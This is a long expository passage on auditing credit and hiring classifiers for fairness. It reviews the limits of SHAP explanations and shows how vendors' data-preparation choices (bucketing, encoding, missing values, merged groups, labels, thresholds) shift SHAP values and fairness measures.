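Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, found the same problem in real data. They trained a model on the Adult income dataset and retrained it so that its output no longer depended on sex. The SHAP value of sex went to zero, but the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people in the test data. The retrained model relied more on marital status and family relationship, which both carry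 information about sex. An honest vendor that deletes the sex column could get a similar result.

Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, question whether any explanation method that uses only inputs and outputs is good enough for a high-stakes audit. They studied partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. Such a plot shows only features that the model takes as inputs, so it may not reveal discrimination through a proxy. They also simulated a hiring system in which 63% of one gender group applied for a job and only 23% of the other did. A model trained on the applicants, who were a skewed sample of job seekers, gave a different plot from one trained on the whole population.

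They left SHAP for later work, but their point about proxies clearly applies to the interventional version, which gives zero to any feature the model ignores. It applies less well to conditional SHAP, which can give a nonzero value to a feature that is not an input. Their doubts are also about explanations, which an auditor does not need in order to measure a gap between groups.

### What one applicant's value leaves open

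A SHAP value can also mislead an auditor who only wants to know how the model uses a feature. Suppose a classifier uses only income. Ann's SHAP value for income is then her score minus the baseline. If her score equals the baseline, the value is zero, even if every extra $1,000 would raise her score. If her score is far above the baseline, the value is large, even if a small rise in income would not change her score.

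Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version of this for every method that, like SHAP, is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values sum to the prediction minus the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function.

The task in the theorems is to infer from one applicant's value how the model responds to changes in one feature near that applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any response you choose, and any number you choose, some model has that response and gives the feature that number as its value. Any test based on the value alone therefore satisfies

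specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity here is the chance of detecting a response when the model has one, and specificity is the chance of finding none when the model has none. Both are measured in the worst case over the models in question. A coin toss gets 0.5 for both, so a SHAP value is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorems assume that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's own value, and that the background data include values outside that neighbourhood. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any response near the applicant with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption, but linear models do not, and SHAP recovers a linear model's response exactly.

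The theorems therefore matter more for age or income than for sex recorded as 0 or 1. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proofs would extend to discrete features, but only those with more than a few possible values. The theorems also concern a single applicant's SHAP value. In the income example, the SHAP values for many applicants would trace out the whole curve, and the theorems don't rule out an auditor using them that way.

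The failure also occurs outside worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them on credit approval, and three image datasets. They tried to infer from SHAP values whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. They found the right answers by changing each feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On some of the tabular tasks, the slope of the output at the applicant's values was a much better guide. An auditor with access to scores can estimate that slope by sending an application twice, with one number changed slightly the second time.

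### Dividing the gap among features

Begley and colleagues apply the Shapley formula to the demographic parity gap in average scores, rather than looking at one feature's SHAP value for one person. This divides the gap among the features, and each feature's share is the difference between the two groups' average SHAP values for that feature. In the postcode example, the interventional value of P averages 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other, so P receives the entire gap of 0.8 and A receives nothing. The conditional version gives each of them 0.4. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, in the SHAP documentation, also divides a demographic parity gap among the features.

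Because the shares must sum to the gap, a vendor cannot hide the total by moving credit from one feature to another. This is an advantage over reading only the value for sex, but the guarantee covers only the total, which the auditor could have calculated without SHAP. When Begley and colleagues removed the model's dependence on sex, the share for sex dropped to zero and the shares for marital status and relationship grew. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that retraining alone can also reverse the ranking of strongly correlated features.

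The division is most useful for showing how a model reached its outcomes. Begley and colleagues also corrected their model to equalise outcomes for men and women. In the corrected model, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and the other features, so the model had reached near-equal outcomes by using sex. This would be a legal problem for a lender, because the CFPB's interpretations do not allow sex as a variable.

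Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, add a statistical test of whether a feature's contribution differs significantly between groups. They ran it on the same census income data with five ways of dividing credit, including the Shapley rule. Under most of the five, age and weekly working hours counted against women, and marital status counted against men. They also report each feature's effect on each group separately. If income raises approvals for both men and women, but more for men, reducing its role will narrow the gap by making both groups worse off. A feature that helps men and hurts women is a better candidate for removal.

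These divisions treat the features as separate causes and ignore how they affect one another. If sex affects working hours and hours affect income, part of the share credited to income comes from hours. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024) describes an alternative that divides the gap among causal paths from the protected attribute to the outcome. To use it, the auditor would need to know how the applicants' features affect one another, which they cannot learn by querying a classifier.

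Mougan and colleagues raise a different objection, that comparing features one at a time can miss a dependence on group. Suppose a score is the first of two coin flips minus the second, each recorded as 0 or 1, and one group consists of everyone whose flips match. That group always scores 0 and the other always scores 1 or −1, but each flip's SHAP values have the same distribution in both groups. The objection is sound for scores but much weaker for yes-or-no decisions, because a group's approval rate describes the whole distribution of its decisions. If every feature's average SHAP value is the same in both groups, the approval rates must be equal.

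### Comparing explanations between groups

Mougan and colleagues say that a model gives equal treatment if the joint distribution of all its features' SHAP values is the same in every group. To test this, they train a second model, the inspector, to guess a person's group from the SHAP values of the other features. They measure its success by the AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the postcode example, the inspector would reach 0.9.

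Equal treatment in this sense implies demographic parity, because the SHAP values sum to the prediction apart from a constant. But a model can satisfy parity without equal treatment. Suppose a lender adds points for income to points for savings. One group tends to have high incomes and low savings, the other has the reverse, and the totals have the same distribution. Approval rates are equal, but the inspector can easily tell the groups apart.

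In their experiments, the inspector stayed near 0.5 when a feature correlated with group but the model had no reason to use it. A similar test on the raw data raised a false alarm. With a model that predicted income from US census data, the inspector distinguished racial groups better from SHAP values than from the predictions alone, and it identified education as a strong source of the difference.

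A high AUC for the inspector is not evidence of disparate treatment in the legal sense. Any model that uses a feature whose distribution differs between groups is likely to fail the test, including a model that uses only income and predicts repayment well. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that an inspector that beats chance proves that the model treats groups differently, even if their outcome rates are identical. That seems too strong for the lender in the savings example, which applies the same sum to everyone, although its applicants differ in how they earn their points. An auditor can still use the inspector to find which features to examine.

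### Asking the classifier directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining a precise question and then querying the model about it many times. They give a guarantee for one such question, which is whether the output responds at all when a feature moves within a set range. The auditor queries the model at n random values in that range. If the model ignores the feature, the test never raises a false alarm. If the feature can change the output by at least ε, the test will detect it with a worst-case probability of

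1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the width of the range and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. The auditor has to know or assume L. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that testing 10 features together, for output changes of more than 1% when the features change by 5%, takes roughly 20,000 queries to reach a sensitivity of 90%. For a single feature, the formula gives five.

When a protected feature has only two values, the auditor can send the same application twice, changing only that feature, and see whether the decision changes. The decision never changes for the lender that decides by postcode, which agrees with interventional SHAP. It changes on the first pair for the lender that decides by A. If a classifier responds to the protected feature for only 1% of applicants, testing about 300 randomly chosen applicants gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. That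 takes 600 queries, far fewer than SHAP needs for a single applicant at the settings above.

Pairs like these detect only direct use, so the auditor still has to compare approval rates between groups to find the effects of proxies. Some pairs will also be unrealistic. For example, if the auditor changes only the sex on a husband's application, the model's output may be a poor guide to how it classifies applications from real women.

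The auditor can vary race only if the interface has a field for it. Without that field, an interventional SHAP value of zero for race would be true but uninformative.

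## Experiments on how data preparation changes SHAP results

An auditor can get different SHAP values for the same classifier depending on how the vendor prepared the data. For example, suppose a lender uses a linear model in which the score rises by 0.01 for each year of age, and the average applicant is 44. Interventional SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the applicant's value minus the average, so an applicant aged 22 gets 0.01 × (22 − 44) = −0.22 for age.

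Now suppose 70% of applicants are under 50, and the vendor's copy of the data lists all of them as 38 and everyone else as 60. The average age in the copy is 0.7 × 38 + 0.3 × 60 = 44.6. The 22-year-old's SHAP value for age is now 0.01 × (38 − 44.6) = −0.066, less than a third of the earlier value, even though the model has not changed.

Bucketing sometimes makes age look more important rather than less. For an applicant aged 44, it changes age's SHAP value from 0 to −0.066. For one aged 49, it changes the value from +0.05 to −0.066, so age appears to count against someone it actually helps.

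The scores change too. The model scores the 22-year-old as if they were 38, which adds 0.16 to their score. If their real score was 0.40 and the threshold is 0.50, the lender refuses them, but the model approves their row in the copy because it scores 0.56.

If the vendor instead trains a new model on the two age ranges, the new model cannot distinguish a 22-year-old from a 49-year-old, so a small SHAP value for age at 22 may describe that model accurately. An auditor who finds a small value in bucketed data needs to know whether the lender's working model uses the same buckets or exact ages.

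Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) prove in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* that re-expressing a feature, such as storing age in months instead of years, does not change its SHAP value as long as different values stay different and the model is adjusted to give the same predictions. Their proof concerns conditional SHAP, but the same is true of interventional SHAP. The result does not cover bucketing, which can give different ages, such as 22 and 49, the same value.

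### Retraining on bucketed data

Hwang and colleagues tested the effect on two prediction tasks, using 2018 census survey data from Virginia. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, from 8 features and about 46,000 records. The other was to predict whether a person had public health insurance, from 16 features and about 25,500 records. Their classifier was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

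In the first set of experiments, they bucketed age in both the training and test data and trained a new model each time. They used ranges that covered equal numbers of years (equal-width) and ranges that held about equal numbers of people (equal-count). On the income task, using more ranges raised age's average SHAP value and its average SHAP rank, which is a feature's place when an auditor orders features by absolute SHAP value. Age was also the top feature for a larger share of people. These results are unsurprising because more ranges give the model more information about age.

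The effect on individuals was less regular. With 5 or 10 ranges, age moved up or down the ranking by as many as 20 places for some people. Where age had been the top feature, it often fell three to five places. With equal-width ranges, ranks were most volatile for people in the third range, so the choice of ranges affected some age groups more than others.

They also retrained the income model with different race categories. The original four were White, Black, Asian and other. Keeping one category separate and merging the remaining three lowered the average SHAP value of race in every case. With White against everyone else, the average fell only slightly, but the share of people for whom race was the top feature fell sharply. With Asian against everyone else, both fell a lot, but race was still the top feature for a few people, and for them its average value was higher than it had been with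 four categories. An auditor who looked only at the average over everyone would miss these people.

Each of these models is new, so the experiments don't show that SHAP described any of them wrongly. A model trained on a merged White and Black category cannot use the race column to tell White and Black applicants apart, but it can still treat them differently through a proxy.

### Keeping the model fixed

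In the second set of experiments, Hwang and colleagues trained the model once on exact ages and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. This setup more closely resembles a lender that makes decisions with exact ages and gives the auditor a coarser copy of the data.

For one person in the income data, age was the most important feature, with a SHAP value of 0.99. After the researchers divided ages into 12 equal-width ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, the value fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth. The model predicted a low income both times. Elsewhere the paper gives the first value as −0.59, which would make the fall smaller but not change the ranks. These values are on a scale where a positive total means a positive prediction, so 0.99 is not 99 percentage points.

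If ages run from 17 to 94, each of the twelve ranges covers about six and a half years, so grouping can have changed this person's age by only a few years. In the linear example, that would change the SHAP value by a few hundredths. But decision trees have thresholds. If a model subtracts 0.2 from the score of anyone under 25, changing an age from 24 to 26 removes the whole penalty.

Hwang and colleagues checked whether the explanations still matched the model by measuring fidelity, the share of people for whom the SHAP values add up to the model's original decision. When they chose age ranges to make age look unimportant, its average rank mostly fell further than with equal-width ranges, while fidelity stayed above 88%.

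An explanation can count as faithful even when its SHAP values have changed a lot. In the linear example, a 22-year-old with a real score of 0.20 would score 0.36 in the bucketed copy. The lender would refuse them at either score, so the explanation counts as faithful, although the value for age has shrunk from −0.22 to −0.066. At the lowest fidelity in the experiments, 88.6%, about one explanation in nine contradicted the model's decision. An auditor who has the lender's original decisions could look for such cases.

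Merging race categories also had a large effect. When White and Black people formed one category and everyone else formed another, race became far less important on both tasks, and its importance fell close to zero on the insurance task. Fidelity was at least 98% for every grouping of race. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal for the model and that merging dilutes it. These results are harder to interpret than those for age. A 38-year-old is a possible applicant, but a model trained on separate categories has no input that means "White or Black", so the result depends on what the model receives instead.

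### Whole features and encoded columns

The income task has only eight features, so age could move at most seven places in a ranking of whole features. Hwang and colleagues gave each category of a categorical feature its own column, and since age moved 20 places, their ranking must have counted at least some of these columns separately. They added up the columns for race but do not state how many columns the ranking covered. The fall of 20 places might therefore mean only that age dropped below 20 columns that all encode occupation.

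How the auditor counts columns can determine which feature ranks first. Suppose a lender approves only applicants who are in group A and have a high income. Half of all applicants are in group A, the rest are in group B, and half of each group have a high income. The table gives the interventional SHAP values for an approved applicant.

| How SHAP handles group | Value of group | Value of income | Top feature |
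|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 0.375 | 0.375 | Tied |
| Two columns, added up | 0.417 | 0.333 | Group |
| Two columns, ranked separately | 0.208 each | 0.333 | Income |

The lender, the applicant and the decision are the same in every row. The values differ because when group has two columns, SHAP divides the credit among three features instead of two. SHAP also runs the model on impossible applicants who are in both groups or neither, which the example assumes the model rejects.

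Amoukou and colleagues show that the common practice of adding up the columns' SHAP values is generally wrong for conditional SHAP. In their simulation, the total for a categorical feature often had the opposite sign from the feature's own SHAP value, and the values of the other features changed too. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls the practice "a common misconception" for interventional SHAP as well. The correct method treats all the columns of a feature as a block that SHAP adds or removes together, which gives 0.375 again in the example.

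Merging four race categories into two also reduces the number of columns, which could explain some of the fall in the importance of race. The experiments do not separate the two effects.

### A fixed model and a measure of noise

SHAP software usually samples, so its values vary slightly between runs on the same data. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) measured this variation and compared the effect of bucketing against it. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained on the Adult income data. Patel kept the trained model fixed and replaced each age with the midpoint of its range, using 3, 5 or 10 ranges. Patel then used SHAP to explain the model's predictions for the same 120 people under every version of age.

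When Patel reran SHAP on unchanged data, age's value typically changed by 0.00036. The table compares this with the effect of bucketing. The last column measures how well the feature order before bucketing agrees with the order afterwards, where 1 means they are identical.

| Age ranges | Median change in age's SHAP value | Multiple of rerun noise | Decisions changed, out of 120 | Median rank correlation |
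|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 equal-width | 0.0215 | 59 | 7 | 0.979 |
| 5 equal-width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 2 | 0.993 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 equal-count | 0.0062 | 17 | 2 | 0.993 |
| 5 equal-count | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 4 | 0.993 |
| 10 equal-count | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 1 | 1.000 |

Bucketing changed the SHAP values more than rerunning did, but it changed few decisions. For between 45% and 94% of people, depending on the bucket ranges, the decision stayed the same but the SHAP value of age moved more than it did in 95% of reruns. The model's accuracy also hardly changed, so a vendor that checked only accuracy would not notice the change in SHAP values.

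The changes are smaller than the multiples suggest. SHAP values here are in units of probability, so the largest median change, 59 times the noise, is about 2 percentage points. With 10 ranges, the median change is about a tenth of a point. An auditor who wants to know whether age mattered a lot or a little would probably reach the same conclusion before and after most of these changes in data preparation, at least for a typical person.

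Patel ran the same test on LIME, another explanation method, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs around one applicant. LIME's value for age moved by more than its own noise only with three ranges. LIME is still not a safer choice for auditors, because its results varied more from run to run, which would make a real effect harder to see, and because its software buckets numerical features by default, a setting Patel had to turn off. SHAP values can also be expected to move more because they must add up to the prediction minus the baseline, so any change in the prediction has to appear among them. A LIME value is a slope, which can stay the same when the prediction moves.

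### The right explanation of a different applicant

Patel proves that bucketing does not make SHAP inaccurate. Each row that interventional SHAP sends to the model combines the applicant's record with a background record, and the age comes from one or the other. Bucketing the age after combining the records therefore gives the same row as bucketing both ages first.

If f is the model, q is the bucketing step, x is the applicant and B is the background data, then

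SHAP(f with q in front, x, B) = SHAP(f, q(x), q(B))

The left side is the model with a bucketing step added, and its input is the applicant's real age. The right side is the original model, with the applicant and the background data already bucketed. The two are equal as long as SHAP samples the same sets of features for both. Patel checked this on 12 people with two ways of bucketing and found no difference.

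In the linear example, −0.066 is therefore the correct value for a 38-year-old compared with a population of 38- and 60-year-olds. It is wrong only as a description of how the lender's model treats a 22-year-old. The same applies to the person whose SHAP value for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37 in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. They attribute such falls to the loss of an unusual value, since an age of 22 stands out in the data and a broad range does not. This explains part of the fall, but the model is also responding to a different age.

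The auditor needs the original age to recover the SHAP value for the 22-year-old. A better SHAP algorithm or more samples would not help, because the algorithm's output is already correct for the input it received. The auditor may be able to detect the bucketing if the lender recorded the real applicant's score, because the model will often return a slightly different score for the bucketed row. Comparing decisions would reveal much less, since bucketing changed at most 7 of the 120 decisions in Patel's experiment.

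### Why the two studies disagree about rankings

Hwang and colleagues report large changes in rank, while Patel reports that rankings barely move, but the two studies counted features differently. Patel's random forest received 106 encoded columns, but the encoding happened inside the model's pipeline, so SHAP ranked only the 12 original features, and none of them could have moved by 20 places.

They also summarised the changes differently. Hwang and colleagues give the largest shifts and the typical fall for people who had age at the top. Patel gives the median correlation for the whole list, which tracks a single feature poorly. If one feature out of 12 moves two places, and the two features it passes move one place each, the correlation is 0.979, which equals the lowest median in Patel's results. Even a fall from first to fifth would give a correlation of 0.93, which most readers would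 read as stable.

With three equal-width ranges, age's own rank in Patel's data moved by at least one place for 80% of people, and the median move was 1.5 places. The median person kept the same top three features in every version. That would still be true if the top three had changed for 40% of people, so it doesn't support Patel's claim that the top of the ranking never moves.

The largest shifts also come from different kinds of experiment. Hwang and colleagues found the 20-place shifts after retraining, which can reorder correlated features even when the data stay the same. Patel trained a second forest on bucketed ages and compared it with the original for 60 people. Age's share of the total SHAP values changed about twice as much as it had with the fixed model and the same number of ranges.

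Other differences may matter too. Random forests average their trees, which tends to smooth out sharp steps, and a sample of 120 people will contain few extreme cases. Neither study varied these factors one at a time. The 20-place shifts probably depend on counting encoded columns, but the fall in one person's age from first to fifth could happen even among eight whole features. It is still unknown how often a fall like that happens when the model is fixed and SHAP ranks whole features. Running both kinds of ranking on the same model would answer this and take little effort.

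### Different answers from the same data

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, studied how SHAP's random choices alone affect its results. They kept the model and the applicant fixed, ran SHAP five times with a fresh sample of 100 background records each time, and ranked whole features.

One applicant in the German credit data had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk. In one of five runs, the top three features were loan size, existing credits and loan length. In another, they were savings, current account status and credit history. Existing credits ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th, and no feature was in the top three in more than three runs. A lender that ran SHAP once would have given this applicant reasons that the next run might not repeat.

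This was an extreme case, since the median applicant in the same data had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs. The table shows results for only the top feature, with a neural network as the classifier.

| Data | People | Top feature not the same in all five runs | Top feature differs between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 198 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
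| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

On the last dataset, which covers borrowers who might fall seriously behind on payments, a single run is little use for identifying the most important feature, probably because several features have similar SHAP values and a small change can reorder them. On this dataset, rankings were sometimes less stable for confident predictions than for uncertain ones. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tested whether each feature's ranking could be distinguished from sampling noise. At a 5% error rate, the test could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the German credit applicants examined.

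Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that rankings moved while values looked stable, which seems to reverse Patel's finding that values moved while rankings were steady. Much of the difference comes from how the studies judged stability. Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded a very small amount of rerun noise. Hwang, Lee and colleagues compared the distance between two whole explanations with the distance they would expect if SHAP had divided the credit partly at random. For 10 features, their threshold works out at about 0.125, nearly six times the largest median change in Patel's table, so almost any pair of runs would look stable by that standard.

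Patel's noise figure may also be too low for an auditor's purposes. The reruns appear to have used the same 40 background records and changed only the sets of features that SHAP sampled. Drawing new background records for each rerun would have increased the noise and reduced the multiples of 2.4 to 59.

SHAP results vary less between runs when the background sample is larger. On Give Me Some Credit, two runs had different top-three features in 49% of comparisons with 100 background records and 19% with 1,600. Runs also agreed much more often when the background data was replaced with a small set of typical records produced by k-means, a clustering method, but the results could differ from those calculated on the full background data. When the classifier was a single decision tree, the top three features differed from the full-data ones in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random samples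 of the same size. Hwang, Lee and colleagues do not call this an error, because changing the background data changes what SHAP values measure. Even so, an auditor should not take agreement between runs as evidence that the values are right for the lender's actual applicants.

### What to record and what to repeat

Repeating SHAP reveals sampling noise but not the effect of bucketing. In the linear example, every run on the vendor's copy would give the 22-year-old a SHAP value of −0.066. The auditor therefore has to find out separately how the data was prepared.

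For each protected feature, the auditor should record its form in the original records, the training data, the working system and the copy. If the feature is grouped into ranges, the auditor should also record the boundaries of each range and the number that represents it. In one of Patel's checks, using the median age in each range instead of the midpoint increased the effect of bucketing by about a third. If the working system and the copy use different forms, the SHAP values do not describe how the lender treats its applicants. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audit rules cover data engineering decisions, but they offer no technical defence.

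The auditor should also report whether SHAP treated each category as a separate feature. It is best to run SHAP on whole features and let the pipeline do the encoding, as both Patel and Hwang, Lee and colleagues did. An auditor who cannot do this can tell SHAP to treat a feature's columns as a block. The audit report should describe the background data and give the SHAP version and the number of feature sets that SHAP sampled.

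Hwang, Lee and colleagues suggest a simple format for reporting repeated runs. For each applicant, they list every feature's median SHAP value over five runs, the range of its values and ranks, and how often it reached the top three. For the German credit applicant, savings had a median value of 0.055, ranked from 1st to 4th, and reached the top three in three of the five runs. A reader can see that savings probably mattered but that its exact rank means little.

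With 10 features and 100 background records, one SHAP run on one applicant can take about 100,000 queries, so five runs can take about 500,000. An auditor who pays for queries may have to limit the runs to a small random sample of applicants.

An auditor can measure how sensitive the SHAP value of age is to coarser data by merging the vendor's age ranges further and rerunning SHAP. Testing the effect of exact ages requires the vendor to supply them, at least for a random sample of applicants, because the auditor can't recover them from the ranges. If the vendor refuses, and the working system uses exact ages, the auditor should report the SHAP values in the linear example as values for applicants aged 38 and 60.

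## How data preparation changes the fairness figures themselves

How a vendor prepares data can change measured approval rates as well as SHAP values. Suppose a lender receives 500 applications from each of two groups and automatically rejects every file with a blank field before the classifier scores anything. The auditor's copy of the data contains only the complete files.

| | Group A | Group B |
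|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 500 | 500 |
| Complete files | 480 | 350 |
| Approved | 240 | 175 |
| Approval rate, complete files | 50% | 50% |
| Approval rate, all applications | 48% | 35% |

In the auditor's copy, the two groups have the same approval rate and the impact ratio is 1. Over all applications, the gap is 13 percentage points and the impact ratio is 0.73. The whole gap comes from the rule about blank fields, which rejects 4% of group A and 30% of group B.

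Queries that start from an encoded row bypass the lender's rule of refusing applications with blank fields. An auditor with access to the lender's online form could leave a field blank and see the refusal, but would still not know how often people in each group leave a field blank, and would have to ask how many applications each group submitted.

Now suppose staff decided the incomplete files by hand, and the auditor knows only how many there were. Group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 48% to 52%, and group B's from 35% to 65%, so the gap could be as large as 17 points in either direction. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) similarly computes the range of fairness figures that fit two partial datasets when an auditor doesn't have a complete one.

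### Who is in the data

Vendors also decide which years, regions and products to include. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows when such selection makes a comparison between groups misleading. An ideal model's predictions remain correct for the people left out if the vendor selects people only by features that the model uses, such as income, but they may not if selection depends on the outcome. For example, a vendor might lose the records of defaulted loans when it sells the loans to a debt collector. A model could then fit the remaining data perfectly and still underestimate the risk of default, and the remaining data would not show the error.

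Pfohl and colleagues conclude that comparing a model's performance across groups may be invalid unless the auditor states how people were selected into the data. Approval rates are even more sensitive to this selection. Selecting people by income, for example, changes the mix of people in each group and therefore the share approved, even though an ideal model's predictions remain correct.

*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025) suggests that skewed selection and wrong labels deserve more attention than missing values. On a dataset about employees, either one at an error rate of 25% reduced predictive performance about as much as missing values at a rate of 50%. However, the errors were chosen to do harm, and the experiment did not measure fairness.

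### Blank fields

The lender could fill in the blanks with typical values instead of rejecting the files. Suppose the classifier then approves 8 of the 20 incomplete files in group A and 60 of the 150 in group B. The approval rates become 49.6% and 47%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.73 to 0.95, even though the applicants and the classifier are the same.

Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, tested how the treatment of missing values in training data affects a model's fairness. They took three complete datasets (German credit, Adult and COMPAS), created missing values at a rate of 50%, and then either deleted the incomplete records or filled them in by one of three methods. They trained four types of model on the resulting data and measured fairness on complete test records.

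Deleting incomplete records most often gave the smallest gaps between groups. Filling in the most common value, or copying from similar records, gave the largest. The choice of method had a statistically significant effect on the demographic parity gap in five of the six combinations of dataset and protected feature, all except race in the Adult data. Why the values were missing mattered much less. The significance tests show that the effect of method is unlikely to be chance, but it could still be small. The 50% rate of missing data is also extreme. Bhatti and colleagues chose it partly because earlier work had found no significant effect from varying the rate between 1% and 10%.

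This result does not mean that a lender can safely discard incomplete files. The experiment deleted records only from the training data, so it removed nobody from the test data, whereas the lender in the example removes people from the count. Bhatti and colleagues also needed a complete dataset to start from, so they removed 3,620 people from the Adult dataset whose records were already incomplete. *Beyond Internal Data* removes such records too, "following the literature".

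An early study, *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019), called ignoring missing values "a rather ugly practice for fairness" and preferred filling them in, because imputation offers a wider range of trade-offs between performance and fairness. That can be true even if deletion gives the smallest fairness gap on average.

Analysts may also leave missing values blank out of habit. In a survey experiment, *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) found that many participants preferred to leave a value missing rather than fill in a plausible replacement. This preference appeared across job roles and levels of seniority.

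If the vendor's interface accepts blank fields and returns scores, an auditor can learn part of how the vendor handles blanks. The auditor can submit an application with income left blank, then resubmit it with different incomes until the score matches. The matching income may be the value the vendor fills in, but this test does not show how the vendor handled blanks in the training data.

### Merged groups

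Suppose the lender also has 500 applicants from group C and approves 305 of them, or 61%. If an analyst merges groups B and C, the merged group's approval rate is (175 + 305)/1,000, or 48%, the same as group A's. If the analyst keeps the groups separate, group B's impact ratio is 35/61, or 0.57.

Real data can hide differences in the same way. *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam et al., 2023) used data from 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital to compare how well risk scores predicted outcomes such as hospital admission for four broad racial groups and for 26 narrower groups within them. The scores' performance often varied more within a broad group than between broad groups. Predictions for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital's data classed as White, were significantly worse than those for White patients overall on all three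 outcomes.

Merging groups is one choice that an auditor can often undo. An auditor whose own audit set records detailed group membership can calculate a rate for each narrow group. If the labels come from the vendor's copy, the detail is gone. Sometimes it was never recorded, as in the hospital data, where 92% of the White patients had reported only the broad category.

### The label

Measures such as equal opportunity depend on what the vendor counts as a good outcome. The lender might call a borrower good if they are never more than 30 days late with a payment, or it might allow 90 days. The table shows made-up results for the same 1,000 applicants and the same decisions, assuming everyone's repayment behaviour is known.

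| Definition of a good borrower | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never more than 30 days late | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 0 points |
| Never more than 90 days late | 210 of 300 (70%) | 165 of 300 (55%) | 15 points |

Neither definition is obviously wrong. The common benchmarks contain similar choices. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) calls the Adult dataset's $50,000 threshold arbitrary and notes that it strongly affects prediction accuracy for some groups.

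An auditor cannot find out what label a model was trained on by querying it, because the interface never exposes the label. The auditor has to ask what the vendor trained the model to predict, then consider whether that is a reasonable proxy for what the decision is supposed to be based on. One widely used health-risk score was trained on a label that was a poor proxy.

### The threshold

If the lender raised its threshold from 0.50 to 0.60, it might approve 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. The gap in approval rates would shrink from 13 percentage points to 12, but the impact ratio would fall from 0.73 to 0.40.

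An auditor who sees scores and decisions can usually find the threshold, which lies between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one, and can then calculate the figures for any other threshold. An auditor who sees only decisions can measure the effect of only the current threshold. Quotas are harder to audit because, if the lender approves the top 10% of applicants each month, each outcome depends on who else applied, which the auditor cannot learn by querying.

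### Thousands of versions of one analysis

Studying these choices one at a time can miss their combined effect. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the reasonable options for each choice, repeat the analysis for every combination, and report all the results. The method comes from psychology, and Simson and colleagues adapted it to fairness.

One study used US census survey data to predict whether people under 65 with low incomes had public health insurance. It varied nine design choices, including which features to leave out, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to bucket age and income, what type of model to train and where to set the threshold. It evaluated a model for each of the 61,440 combinations of options. It measured fairness by the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between racial groups, one in the share of people with public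 insurance whom the model classifies correctly and the other in the share of people without it whom the model classifies wrongly. The measure ranges from 0, meaning no gap, to 1.

The results covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy was only weakly correlated with fairness (0.19). The most important choice was how to split the data into training and test sets, in particular whether to force both sets to have the same share of each race or each outcome. This choice accounted for 37.5% of the variance in the fairness measure. Its interaction with the threshold accounted for another 31.3%, and the threshold alone for 8.1%. No other choice or combination reached 1%. Bucketing age, which can change SHAP values considerably, was not among the top ten.

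The split probably matters so much because the measure takes the largest difference between any two racial groups, and the smallest group made up about one in 10,000 training records. If the test set includes only two insured people from that group, the model's success rate for them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One person can then produce a very large gap, and the split determines who that person is. Repeating the analysis with five random seeds gave similar results, but it did not make the group larger. Some of the spread is therefore probably sampling noise, which a confidence interval for each group would have shown.

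In a second study, Simson and colleagues left each model unchanged and varied only how they evaluated it. They either merged the minority groups or kept them separate, included or excluded small groups, and used the whole test set or one of six subsets, such as people in Los Angeles. This gave 28 evaluations per model. For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest fairness scores differed by at least 0.9. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.64 under the standard evaluation and 0, the best possible score, under another.

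The 28 evaluations differ in what they measure and in how sound they are. A result for Los Angeles describes only Los Angeles, and the researchers strongly discourage leaving out small groups. But all these choices determine which rows and labels go into the test, and an auditor who works from the vendor's copy of the data lets the vendor make many of them.

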